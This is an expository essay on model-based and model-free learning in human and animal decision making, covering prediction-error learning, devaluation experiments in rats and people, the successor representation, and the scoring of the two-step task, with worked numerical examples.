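# Planning and habit in human choice: what model-based and model-free learning imply about reward maximisation

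## The question and the basic terms

Model-based and model-free learning are two ways in which people and animals can use past experience of reward to choose what to do. A model-based chooser plans by working out, from what it has learned about the consequences of actions, which action should bring the most reward. A model-free chooser relies on a value stored for each action, built up from past reward, and does not represent what the action leads to. The distinction comes from computer science. Since the mid-2000s psychologists and neuroscientists have used it to study deliberation and habit, and their experiments suggest that people do both, in proportions that vary with the person and the circumstances. Some writers on human values have used this research as evidence on the broader question of whether people maximise reward at all.

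Most people know the mixture of planning and habit from their own mistakes. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, by Drummond and Niv, describes someone who has moved house. This person can easily plan a new route home from work, but may make the wrong turn toward the old address while talking to a friend or listening to the radio.

The wrong turn can be explained in three ways. It may have been a failure of planning, because the driver wanted to get home and knew where home was, but the conversation took up the attention needed to work out a route. It may have been a stored action, in which the junction at the end of a working day triggers a left turn, as it has for years, regardless of the driver's aims. Or it may have come from a learned value. Turning left here has often led to a warm house, and each arrival raised the value the driver attaches to the turn. That value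 is still higher than the alternative's because no experience has yet lowered it. The stored action and the learned value would look the same to a passenger. They differ in what the driver has kept from the past, which is either a link from junction to turn or an estimate of how much reward the turn brings.

Psychologists disagree about such cases. Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska hold that goals drive habits, so that even the Stroop effect (people struggle to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour) could reflect an entrenched goal of reading the word. Discover's *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?* objects that the goal account may not predict anything that an automatic account does not. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) think the two accounts do make different predictions. They reanalysed data on action slips, which are errors like the wrong turn, and found that habitual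 responses became active whatever the person's goals were, although people could also perform those responses while pursuing a goal. This is evidence against a hidden goal behind every habit, but goals could still guide behaviour on ordinary days, when the habitual turn is also the one the person wants to take.

Habitual behaviour also responds to its surroundings. Drummond and Niv point out that someone walking home out of habit still turns at the right corner. Scientific American's *Should Habits or Goals Direct Your Life?* gives the example of a road closed for construction, which may return a driver to goal-directed control. Watching one drive home therefore tells researchers little about which description is right, because on most drives every description predicts the same turn. They need situations in which the predictions differ.

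### Reward, value and prediction error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to collect reward. The agent is whatever makes the choices, such as a rat, a driver or a program. At each moment it is in some state, which is its situation as far as it can tell that situation apart from others. For a driver, being at the junction in the evening on the way home could be one state. In each state the agent has some possible actions, such as turning left or driving on, and the action it takes affects which state comes next, perhaps only with some probability.

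After an action, the agent may receive a reward signal, a number that trains the learner by strengthening or weakening what led to it. The signal is a quantity inside the learner, distinct from the events in the world that set it off, such as getting food, money or a warm house. In a computer program, a designer writes the rule that produces the signal. In a brain, no one has found a single master signal of this kind, and many systems probably contribute.

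An agent's policy specifies which action it takes in each state, or how likely it is to take each action. The value of a state or action is the reward the agent can expect to follow from it, both immediately and later. A dull stretch of motorway gives no reward itself but can have a high value because it leads home. In everyday use, a person's "values" are the things they care about, and arguments in this area sometimes shift from one sense to the other unnoticed.

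Values have to come from somewhere, and in the simplest scheme they come from surprise. The agent compares the reward it obtained with the value it expected, and the difference is the prediction error. It then moves the old value some fraction of the way toward the new evidence. That fraction is the learning rate:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose the left turn has a value of 0.5, the driver takes it and receives a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Multiplying this by the learning rate gives 0.25, so the new value is 0.75. A second reward of 1 raises the value to 0.875. If the driver then moves house and the next left turn, towards the old house, brings a reward of 0, the prediction error is −0.875 and the value falls to 0.4375. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first reward would have raised the value only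 from 0.5 to 0.55. A low learning rate therefore makes the agent learn more slowly but also react less to a single bad outcome.

Most rewards arrive several steps after the choice that mattered, and the formula needs one addition to cope with this. As Drummond and Niv explain, the agent counts as "obtained" both the immediate reward and the value of the state in which it now finds itself:

prediction error = reward + value of the new state − value of the action taken

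If the left turn pays nothing at once but leads into a street with a value of 0.8, and the turn had a value of 0.5, the prediction error is 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. At a learning rate of 0.5 the value of the turn rises to 0.65, before the driver has reached any front door. Over many trips value spreads backward in this way from the reward to the earlier choices that lead to it. (Many models also shrink rewards that lie further off, which changes the numbers and not the principle.)

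A reward that the agent fully expected produces no prediction error and therefore no learning, however large the reward is. This is one reason to distinguish reward from prediction error. The distinction also matters for the brain, because the chemical messenger dopamine appears to carry prediction errors to the circuit that Drummond and Niv associate with habit, although popular accounts often treat dopamine as reward itself.

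Textbooks commonly give such an agent a single objective, to maximise its total reward over the long run. This is a fair description of the problem the designer has set. It is less clear whether it also describes the trained agent's goal, because the arithmetic above only adjusts numbers attached to actions, and an agent can choose by those numbers without representing a reward signal.

### Thorndike's cats and Tolman's maps

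The idea that reward strengthens behaviour is much older than the equations. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, called it the law of effect. Under this law, a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur there. Discomfort weakens the connection. The connection changes more when the satisfaction or discomfort is greater.

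A law like this is empty if satisfaction is defined as whatever strengthens a response. Thorndike instead defined a satisfying state of affairs by other behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain and preserve. He did not think that satisfiers were always good for the animal, and he counted overeating and alcohol among the very potent satisfiers of human beings. He also noticed how much timing matters. He imagined four boxes from which a cat could escape to freedom and food by turning a button, with the door opening after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. He wrote that the cat would learn fastest in the one-second box and would almost certainly never form the habit in the five-hundred-second box.

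Thorndike proposed a law of exercise alongside the law of effect, by which repetition alone also strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. He argued that these two laws account for all learning, including what people call imitation and reasoning. On his account, as Hearst puts it, animals did not come to "expect" anything. Satisfaction strengthened the connection, and the cat then tended to turn the button.

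Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought this left out most of what a rat does in a maze. In "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948), he compared his rivals' picture of the brain to a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming calls to outgoing lines. He compared his own to a control room, where the animal turns its impressions into a tentative map of routes and surroundings. In the usual modern reading, Tolman's rat learns what its actions lead to. If the food used in the maze makes the rat ill elsewhere, Tolman's rat should therefore lose interest in going to it, while Thorndike's should keep going until it has made the trip and found the result unpleasant.

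The usual reading may give Tolman slightly too much credit. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that the map was a metaphor, and at times an actual diagram, for the causes of behaviour, and that Tolman was arguing with other behaviourists about the place of physiology in psychology. Tolman barely mentioned the maps again in the remaining twelve years of his career, which would be odd if he had just overturned his field. However, he also wrote that something like a field map "gets established in the rat's brain", which Delmore has to treat as a figure of speech. The history matters less here than the idea later researchers took from it, that an animal can learn an internal model and consult it before acting.

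Experiments with rats eventually supported both sides. Rats moderately trained to press a lever for food pressed much less once the experimenters had made the food unattractive, while extensively trained rats kept pressing. In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that brains have one system that looks up stored values and another that searches a learned model of consequences, and that the system with the more certain estimate determines the choice. They simulated this proposal on a computer and reproduced the pattern in the existing rat studies, without running new animal experiments.

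The modellers also reject a popular story, found in economics and elsewhere, in which an impulsive part of the brain interferes with a rational one. In their account both systems are "pursuing identical rational ends", and habit does so with less computation. Both systems in the simulation estimate the probability of eventually receiving a reward because the modellers designed them to. The shared end is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a finding from the rats, which matters if the phrase is quoted in an argument about human nature.

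### From habits to human values

A 2012 essay on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, went beyond the original research. It suggested that people might have a hidden utility function, meaning a consistent numerical ranking of outcomes, that would be visible in their planning if simpler systems did not also influence their choices. The author hoped that such a ranking might help specify what an artificial intelligence should do on humanity's behalf.

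Ten years later Quintin Pope and Alex Turner reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same broad facts about learning and reward. "Humans are not reward-maximizers, they are value shard-executors," they wrote. A shard, as they use the term, is a learned influence on decisions, built by past reward and active in certain contexts. It steers a person toward particular things, such as juice or the company of a friend. They too had artificial intelligence in mind, and they looked to humans as the only learners they knew of that reliably come to care about things in the world.

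The experiments and this debate do not start from the same question. The experiments measure how people arrive at a choice: how far they work out consequences, and how far they rely on what paid off before. The debate concerns what the choices are for. A driver could plan a route in order to get home, or could in principle plan it for the sake of the reward signal that getting home sets off, and an observer would see the same careful driving. Whether evidence about how people choose can tell anyone what they are choosing for is therefore a substantial question of its own. It bears on three descriptions of a person:

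- A reward maximiser would choose the reward signal over the things that usually bring it, if the two came apart.
- A shard executor makes choices that come from its shards, and not from pursuit of the reward signal.
- A pursuer of learned goals has come, through experience, to want certain outcomes other than the reward signal, and chooses actions because it expects them to bring those outcomes about.

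A shard executor and a pursuer of learned goals can be hard to tell apart, because Pope and Turner allow that some shards use planning. They differ most clearly when the surroundings change. A shard has the most influence in situations like those where reward formed it, and may have little elsewhere. Someone with a settled goal of getting home should still want to get there from an unfamiliar town, and should look for a new way to do so.

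## Model-free and model-based control

A driver trying to get home from an unfamiliar town cannot rely on a record of turns that worked in the past, but can still use knowledge of how places connect. Reinforcement learning formalises the first kind of knowledge in a model-free algorithm and the second in a model-based one. An experimenter can classify a choice as model-free or model-based only by comparing it with what each algorithm would have done, so the details of the algorithms matter.

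### Looking values up

A model-free controller keeps one number for every action in every state. This is the cached value, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s. At the moment of choice the controller looks up the numbers for the available actions and favours the highest. (Most models add some randomness, so that the better action wins usually but not always.)

The numbers come from prediction errors, as they did for the driver's left turn. One common version of the rule has the name SARSA, after the items that go into each update: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, write its prediction error as follows, where r is the reward and s′ and a′ are the next state and action:

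prediction error = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

As before, the old value moves by this error times the learning rate, here written α.

Suppose a rat presses a lever, cheese drops into a tray, and the rat eats it. Pressing brings no reward in itself, eating brings a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and all values start at 0. The first meal raises the value of eating to 0.5, but the value of pressing stays at 0 because eating was still worth 0 when the rat pressed. On the second trial, eating is already worth 0.5 when the rat presses, so the value of pressing rises to 0.25. In a chain of ten actions, the value of the first action would stay at 0 until the tenth trial.

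An eligibility trace speeds this up. It is a temporary mark on each action the agent has just taken, and it fades by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, with every further step. Each later prediction error then changes all the marked actions, in proportion to what remains of their marks. For a sequence of two actions, *Of goals and habits* gives an update that looks like this for the rat:

new Q(press) = old Q(press) + α × [Q(eat) − Q(press)] + α × λ × [r − Q(eat)]

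If λ is 0, the last term vanishes and the rat learns slowly, as just described. If λ is 1, the value of eating cancels out and the final reward directly updates the value of pressing, so the first meal raises it from 0 to 0.5. With a λ of 0.5, the first meal would raise it to 0.25. The trace only determines how strongly a reward changes the values of earlier choices, and gives the controller no knowledge of cheese.

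Choosing by cached values takes almost no computation, but good values take many trials to learn and are hard to correct. Drummond and Niv explain that a cached value is a total of everything the agent expects to follow, stored without its separate parts. An agent that hears about a roadblock therefore cannot work out how much the roadblock should change the value of a turn.

### Working values out

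A model-based controller stores a model of the task. The model has a transition table, T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a list of the rewards available in each state. The controller can learn the transitions without any reward at all, from surprise at where it ended up:

state prediction error = 1 − T(s, a, s′)

new T(s, a, s′) = old T(s, a, s′) + η × state prediction error

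Here η is another learning rate. The controller multiplies the probabilities of the states that did not occur by 1 − η, so that all the probabilities still sum to 1. If the rat starts by treating cheese and no cheese as equally likely, and η is 0.2, one delivery of cheese raises the probability of cheese from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers the probability of no cheese to 0.4.

To choose, the controller computes the value of each action from these tables, using an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

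Q(s, a) = sum over every s′ of T(s, a, s′) × [r(s′) + highest Q(s′, a′)]

For each state the action might lead to, the controller adds the reward there to the value of the best next action and weights the total by the probability of that state. The equation is recursive, since the value of the next action comes from the same calculation one step further on. The controller therefore follows the branches to the end of the task and works back.

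With two actions to choose from at each step, the number of possible sequences doubles with every step and reaches 1,024 after ten, even before allowing for chance. Any real planner therefore has to ignore some branches, and Daw and colleagues assumed that each further step of search adds error to the estimate. They also noted that a common compromise in computer science is to search a few steps ahead and use cached values for the rest, so a single decision can involve both kinds of control. Drummond and Niv compare this to expert chess players, who in the middle of a game rarely plan many moves ahead and rely on a sense of which positions are good.

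Planning makes better use of experience than model-free learning does. When a model-based controller learns a new fact about the world, it can update the value of every action affected by that fact as soon as it recalculates. Gläscher and colleagues tested whether people do this. In the first half of their experiment, participants made 80 rounds of choices on instruction, without rewards, and could learn only which pictures tended to follow which button presses. A model-free controller would have learned nothing from this half. The experimenters then told participants how much money each final picture was worth. On the first free choice, 13 of the 18 participants picked the better option. That is a small majority in a small group, but a second check is more convincing. A model that learned from each participant's actual sequence of pictures explained their later choices better than 99.6%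 of models trained on shuffled sequences. Once rewards began to arrive, the choices fitted a mixture of both controllers, and the share of planning declined quickly.

### The poisoned cheese

Suppose the lever delivers cheese on 80% of presses, and the rat has pressed it so many times that neither controller has anything left to learn. The cached value of pressing has settled around 0.8. The planner uses its table to calculate 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Exploring the rest of the cage is worth 0.2 under both controllers, so either would press the lever.

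The experimenter moves the rat to another cage, feeds it the same cheese and makes the rat ill. If the rat is a planner, the value it assigns to cheese drops from 1 to, say, −1. When it returns to the lever, it computes the value of pressing as 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.8 and doesn't press, even though it hasn't pressed the lever since the cheese became associated with illness.

The cached value is still 0.8, because only a prediction error can change it and no press has yet produced one. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ at 1, the first poisoned meal earned by pressing the lever would give an error of −1 − 0.8 = −1.8 and lower the value to 0.62. It would take four such meals for the value of pressing to fall below that of exploring the cage.

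In the simulation by Daw and colleagues, both the model-free and model-based controllers could learn that the food had gone bad, but only the model-based controller used this when choosing actions earlier in the sequence. A model-free rat, relying on cached values, might press the lever eagerly and then ignore the food.

### Devaluation in rats

Adams and Dickinson developed the laboratory version of this test in the early 1980s. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food, then devalue the food by feeding the rat its fill or by pairing the food with an injection that causes nausea. They then return the rat to the lever and count its presses. They deliver no food during this phase, because getting the devalued food after a press would let a model-free rat learn to press less. Unrewarded pressing also lowers cached values, so the experimenters compare these rats with others whose food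 was not devalued.

The basic finding, that heavily trained rats keep pressing while moderately trained rats cut back, has important exceptions. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Actions close to the food, such as putting the head into the food tray, also remain sensitive, though the evidence for this is somewhat thinner. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When tested after a full meal, the rats went on pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. This shows that one action can be habitual when the next is not.

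The effects of brain damage are better evidence for two processes than the pressing alone. Heavily trained rats become sensitive to devaluation again after damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, while moderately trained rats lose their sensitivity after damage to the prelimbic cortex, towards the front of the brain. Each pattern can therefore persist without the region that the other needs.

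Devaluing a food changes some actions only if the rat has already tasted the food in its new condition, for example when full. The usual explanation is that the goal-directed system has to learn the new value by experience. Daw and colleagues suggested instead that tasting the food makes the planner's estimate more certain, so that the planner controls the action rather than the cache. If so, devaluation should work without the taste in rats whose caching system has been disabled.

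### Devaluation in people

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people behave like the rats. Their 31 participants trained for one or three days, pressing keys for two snacks, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five attempts to produce habits by overtraining, all of which failed. In one, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two training trials with each signal and others 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students so. Longer training did not make them more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal. Another version used loud noise, a third used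 a task with rewards, and two repeated the snack experiment.

Two later teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also failed to find the effect of training with the snack task. But they noticed that most people in both groups had not reduced their pressing for the unwanted snack. Perhaps the task produced habits so readily that one day was enough and extra days made no difference.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a more mundane explanation, that many of these people still wanted the snack because they knew they could take it home and didn't have to eat it on the spot. The researchers replaced food with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, longer training again did not produce more habitual responding. Most students now adjusted strongly to the change, but more did so after long training (40 of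 52) than after short training (31 of 55), the opposite of what overtraining should do.

In all three datasets, people who still liked the devalued outcome tended to change their behaviour least. The correlations were only between 0.20 and 0.32, so failed devaluation probably does not explain every case in which people kept pressing. The experiment also had no comparison group that ate to fullness, and an instruction about losing money may itself encourage people to think. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a day of key-pressing had already made most people as habitual as they could become.

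Changing what an action causes, instead of what its outcome is worth, has not helped researchers detect habits in people. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, trained people to press keys for coins and then made coins more likely when they did not press. In the first of three experiments, participants practised one key for 24 two-minute blocks and another for six. After the change, they pressed both keys less than half as often, and the reduction was about the same for each.

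Hardwick and colleagues trained people to make particular responses to particular pictures, then changed some of the pairings. People made the old response more often after long training, but only when they had a fraction of a second to prepare. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, tested whether time pressure would also expose habits in the devaluation test. Two groups practised the same responses for six days, 1,440 trials in all. When the correct responses changed, participants with less than half a second to prepare responded correctly on 64% of the changed trials, against 89% of the unchanged ones, and the gap shrank with more time. When an outcome lost its value, participants withheld the response on about 83% of the relevant trials even at the shortest preparation times, and extra time made little difference.

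As of 2026, the disagreement is mostly about how to measure habits. Few of these researchers doubt that people have them. But the standard devaluation test has not reliably shown that practice makes people insensitive to outcomes, and the task that does show an effect of practice has people swap one response for another without changing the reward's value. A person who fails a devaluation test may have a strong habit, may be planning badly, or may still want the devalued reward, and the test alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

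### Habit, Pavlovian responses and System 1

Model-free control is distinct from habit. A habit is an observed behaviour, a response that persists when its outcome is unwanted, whereas model-free control is a proposed mechanism. A high cached value is one possible cause of such persistence, and a direct link from situation to response, with no value attached, is another. Model-free control can also change quickly, because a cached value can collapse after one bad trial if the learning rate is high. The SARSA update does not make a response harder to undo after a thousand repetitions than after ten. In the theory of Daw and colleagues, long training matters because it makes the cached estimate more certain, and so more likely to control behaviour.

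Ease is not a reliable sign of model-free control either. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, use the example of learner drivers, who plan each manoeuvre at first and later change gear automatically. But someone who changes gear without thinking may still stop as soon as they hear that the clutch is broken. An effortless action may also have begun as a plan. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, a brain-imaging study of 17 people, found traces of both kinds of valuation in a signal that researchers had usually treated as purely model-free. It raised the possibility that a model-free learner could store the results of planning and later act on them without planning again.

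An animal makes a Pavlovian response, such as salivating at a bell, to a signal of reward whether or not the response helps it get the reward. Model-free control, by contrast, strengthens an action because of what followed when the animal performed it. Daw and colleagues suggest that the predictions behind Pavlovian responses may come from both cached values and a learned model. Some of these responses adjust at once to the animal's needs, as when salt-deprived rats approach a signal for salt that they used to avoid.

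Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, place model-free and model-based control in the tradition of dual-system theories such as Daniel Kahneman's. Model-free control resembles his "System 1", or fast and automatic thinking, but System 1 also includes reading a word or seeing that a face is angry, which do not require a stored value for any action. Kool and colleagues also point out that the two controllers can cooperate, whereas the popular contrast suggests that they are rivals. A commuter may check the traffic report out of habit, because checking has been useful before, and then use it to plan a route.

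### The successor representation

There is also an algorithm that lies between the two controllers. The successor representation stores, for each action, how often the agent can expect to visit each future state after taking it, usually with distant visits counting for less. Call this number M(s, a, s′). The agent keeps rewards in a separate list and combines the two when it has to choose:

Q(s, a) = sum over every s′ of M(s, a, s′) × r(s′)

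For the rat at the lever, M for cheese is 0.8. When the cheese goes bad, its reward changes from 1 to −1 and the value of pressing changes at once to −0.8, just as it does for the planner. But the agent computes this value by multiplying the stored prediction M by the new reward, without searching through any sequence of events.

The successor representation differs from planning when the route to a reward changes. Suppose the rat learns, away from the lever, that a new barrier stops it from reaching the tray. A planner changes one entry in its transition table and works out that pressing no longer leads to a meal. A basic successor representation keeps the old prediction that pressing leads to eating until new experience of pressing corrects it. Passing a devaluation test is therefore good evidence against a purely cached value but weak evidence for step-by-step planning.

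### The quantity that both controllers estimate

Before the cheese went bad, the cache and the planner both gave pressing a value of 0.8, because both were estimating the reward expected to follow. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* states this explicitly for the model that researchers fit to human choices, in which both strategies learn the expected future return of each action in each state. "Return" means total reward, with later rewards possibly counting for less.

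SARSA's estimates do not always match the values given by the Bellman equation. SARSA estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, including its mistakes, while the Bellman equation defines that value assuming the agent then takes the best available action. The two converge as the agent gains experience and settles on the best actions, provided the world stays the same. They diverge when the world changes because the cached values are out of date.

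In the formal theory, the model-based and model-free controllers both estimate expected future reward. Modellers can therefore combine them by taking a weighted average of their two values for each action, which would make no sense if the values estimated different things. The mixing weight w is the model-based controller's share. If one person's w is 0.3 and another's is 0.6, the second person's choices depend more on computing expected future reward from a model and less on looking up a stored estimate of it.

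## The two-step task and its scores

A devaluation test yields little data, because an experimenter can spoil a person's appetite for a snack only once or twice. To estimate a mixing weight for one person, researchers need many choices on which a planner and a cached-value learner would disagree. Nathaniel Daw and four colleagues designed the two-step task to produce such choices, and introduced it in 2011 in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*. A session has about 200 trials. On each trial, the payoffs at the end of a short sequence change slightly, and the experimenters record how the choice at the start responds. Much of the later research on planning in people, including people with compulsive symptoms, uses this task or a variant.

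### What the participant does

The participant sees two coloured boxes on a screen, each containing a Tibetan character. The characters serve only as labels, so we can call them A and B. The participant has two seconds to pick one. The chosen box moves to the top of the screen, the other fades, and a second pair of boxes appears in a new colour, such as pink or blue. The participant picks one of these and then sees either a pound coin or a zero. After a short pause, the next trial begins with A and B again.

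Choosing A leads to the pink pair 70% of the time and the blue pair 30%. Choosing B leads to the blue pair 70% of the time and the pink pair 30%. These odds stay fixed throughout. The 70% outcome of a first choice is called its common transition, and the 30% outcome is called its rare transition.

Each of the four second-stage options has its own chance of producing a coin. After every trial, a computer randomly raises or lowers each chance, usually by a couple of percentage points, keeping it between 25% and 75%. A pink option that pays well early in the session may therefore pay badly a hundred trials later.

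The drift in payoffs gives people a reason to keep learning. It should also keep them planning, because it should stop cached values from becoming certain enough to replace planning. In the experiment by Gläscher and colleagues, which had the same 70/30 transitions but fixed payoffs, planning soon declined. The 2011 experiment found no significant decline in planning.

The experimenters told participants that the payoff chances would change, that the transition odds would not, and that each first choice led mainly to one of the two pairs, but not which choice led to which pair. How well people understand such instructions affects the scores a good deal. Everyone then practised for 50 trials with different pictures. The computer swapped the left and right positions of the options at random, so pressing the same button twice did not always mean making the same choice. In the real session, participants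 completed 201 trials in a brain scanner and earned 20 pence for each pound coin on the screen.

### A reward after a rare transition

Suppose the participant picks A, gets the blue pair, which rarely follows A, and then picks a blue option that yields a coin. A model-free learner raises its cached value of A because a reward followed that choice, so it becomes more likely to pick A again. A planner raises its estimate of the blue option instead. Because B usually leads to the blue pair, the planner becomes more likely to switch to B.

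A commuter could face the same choice. Her usual bus takes a diversion down a street it almost never uses, and she discovers an excellent bakery there. If she repeats the choice that led her there, she takes the same bus tomorrow, but to get back to the bakery she should take the bus that normally runs down that street.

Common transitions are much less informative. After a common transition and a coin, both kinds of learner favour A, the model-free learner because a coin followed that choice and the planner because A usually leads back to the option that produced the coin. After a common transition and a zero, both tend to become less likely to choose A. A zero after a rare transition separates them in the opposite direction from a coin, because the model-free learner lowers its value for A, while the planner lowers its value for the blue pair and therefore for B.

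Since 30% of transitions are rare and the options are rewarded about half the time, a session of 201 trials contains only about 30 rewarded rare transitions. That is far more than a devaluation test offers, but still few for estimating one person's tendency to plan.

### The repetition score and the planning score

The simplest analysis measures how the events of one trial affect whether the participant repeats or switches their first choice on the next. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* describes this comparison as the most widely used method for the task.

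An invented participant repeats their first choice 80% of the time after a common transition and a coin, and 70% of the time after a rare transition and a coin. Without a coin, they repeat it 50% of the time after a common transition and 60% after a rare one. On average, a coin raises the chance of repeating from 55% to 75%. This 20-point rise is the simplest form of the repetition score.

The planning score measures how much a coin's effect on repeating a choice depends on the transition. For the same participant, a coin raised the chance of repeating by 30 percentage points after common transitions (from 50% to 80%) and by 10 after rare ones (from 60% to 70%). The planning score is the difference, 20 points.

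A model-free learner whose first-stage values follow the final reward alone (λ = 1) should have a positive repetition score and a planning score of zero, because the transition makes no difference to how it learns. A pure planner should be more likely to repeat its first-stage choice if a coin followed a common transition, and less likely if the coin followed a rare one. These two effects roughly cancel in the repetition score and add up in the planning score.

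In practice researchers usually take both scores from a logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several predictors. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, write it in this form:

chance of repeating = 1 / (1 + exp[−(b₀ + b₁ × reward + b₂ × transition + b₃ × reward × transition)])

Reward is +1 for a coin and −1 for a zero, and transition is +1 for common and −1 for rare. Their product is +1 after a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one, when a planner should tend to repeat its choice. It is −1 in the other two cases, when a planner should tend to switch. The repetition score is b₁ and the planning score is b₃. The constant b₀ measures any tendency to stick with the same character regardless of events, and b₂ measures any tendency to repeat after common transitions, whether or not they were rewarded.

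The two scores separate the two strategies this neatly only because all the payoffs in the original design drift around 50%, which is not the case in several later versions of the task. The scores also look back only one trial, whereas values depend on many. With a learning rate of 0.5, a coin's contribution to an option's value halves with each new experience of that option. Some researchers therefore add earlier trials to the regression. Others fit a complete learning model to the sequence of choices, as Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) explain in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*

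### The hybrid model

The complete model used in 2011 computes a cached value and a planned value for each first-stage option and takes a weighted average:

Qnet = w × QMB + (1 − w) × QMF

QMF comes from SARSA with an eligibility trace, and QMB from the Bellman equation. In this task the planned values depend only on the better option in each pair:

QMB(A) = 0.7 × best pink value + 0.3 × best blue value

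QMB(B) = 0.3 × best pink value + 0.7 × best blue value

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the planner's preference for A over B is 0.4 × (best pink value − best blue value). The factor of 0.4 is the gap between 70% and 30%, so even a large difference between the pairs gives a planner only a moderate preference between A and B.

The second-stage choice leads directly to the coin or the zero, so there is nothing left to plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* explains that the two strategies coincide at this stage. Both learn the value of a pink or blue option from prediction errors. A "pure planner" in this model therefore still learns payoffs by trial and error, and plans only the step from the first choice to the second.

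A formula called the softmax turns the values into probabilities. For a choice between A and B it is:

chance of choosing A = exp[β × Qnet(A)] / (exp[β × Qnet(A)] + exp[β × Qnet(B)])

The parameter β sets how consistently the person chooses the option with the higher value. At β = 0, both options are equally likely to be chosen. At β = 5, an advantage of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of choosing the better option, and an advantage of 0.5 gives 92%. The 2011 model also adds a small bonus to whichever first-stage option the person chose last time, to allow for a tendency to repeat choices regardless of their value.

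### One trial worked through

In this example, every option starts with a value of 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5, λ is 1, β is 5, and there is no stickiness bonus. Feher da Silva and Hare used the same learning rate and β in their simulations because both are close to the typical estimates from 2011. The person chooses A, makes a rare transition to the blue pair, picks a blue option and gets a coin.

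The prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the value of that blue option rises to 0.75. Because λ is 1, the coin also directly updates the cached value of A, which rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. The cached value of B stays at 0.5.

The planned values use the new value of the blue option:

QMB(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

QMB(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

A purely model-free person (w = 0) now prefers A by 0.25 and, under the softmax, has a 78% chance of repeating A. A pure planner (w = 1) prefers B by 0.10 and has a 38% chance of repeating A. For someone with w = 0.39, the combined value of A is 0.39 × 0.575 + 0.61 × 0.75 = 0.682 and the combined value of B is 0.39 × 0.675 + 0.61 × 0.50 = 0.568, which gives a 64% chance of repeating A.

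The same arithmetic gives the chance of repeating A after each of the four possible trials:

| What happened after choosing A | w = 0 | w = 0.39 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, coin | 78% | 72% | 62% |
| Rare transition, coin | 78% | 64% | 38% |
| Common transition, no coin | 22% | 32% | 50% |
| Rare transition, no coin | 22% | 32% | 50% |

The 50% entries arise because, at first, a single failure to pay does not lower the value of the pair. When a blue option fails to pay, its value falls to 0.25, but the other blue option is still worth 0.5, and the planner would choose that one next time. Later in a session, when one option in a pair has become clearly better than the other, a disappointing result from the better one does lower the value of the pair.

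After the rewarded rare transition, the model-free learner credits A with the whole rise of 0.25. The planner divides the rise between A and B according to how often each leads to blue, which puts B ahead by only 0.10. A and B are therefore equally attractive when w is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10), or about 0.71. Someone with a w of 0.6 would still be slightly more likely to repeat A than to switch, despite giving more weight to planning than to cached values.

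For the same reason, the ratio of the two scores does not measure the balance between the two strategies. Applying the regression formula to the four percentages in the middle column gives a repetition score of 0.76 and a planning score of 0.10, even though planning has 39% of the weight.

Stickiness also changes the raw percentages. The typical stickiness bonus in 2011 was 0.11. Adding it to A raises the pure planner's chance of repeating from 38% to 51%, so its preference for switching no longer shows. Researchers therefore have to compare rows of the table to judge planning.

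### What the 2011 experiment found

The 17 participants were healthy adults with an average age of about 26. As a group, they had clearly positive repetition and planning scores. If coins had no effect on repetition, the chance of a result this strong would be less than one in a hundred million. The corresponding chance for the planning score is less than one in twenty thousand. The transition by itself had no detectable effect, as both theories predict. Participants also had a strong general tendency to repeat their last choice.

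Individuals differed a good deal. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* reports a reliably positive repetition score in 14 people and a reliably positive planning score in 10. Seven people had both effects, seven had only the repetition effect, and three had only the planning effect, so the group average describes fewer than half of the participants well. The regression also used the group's results to adjust each person's estimate, which reduces noise but can make people look more alike than they are.

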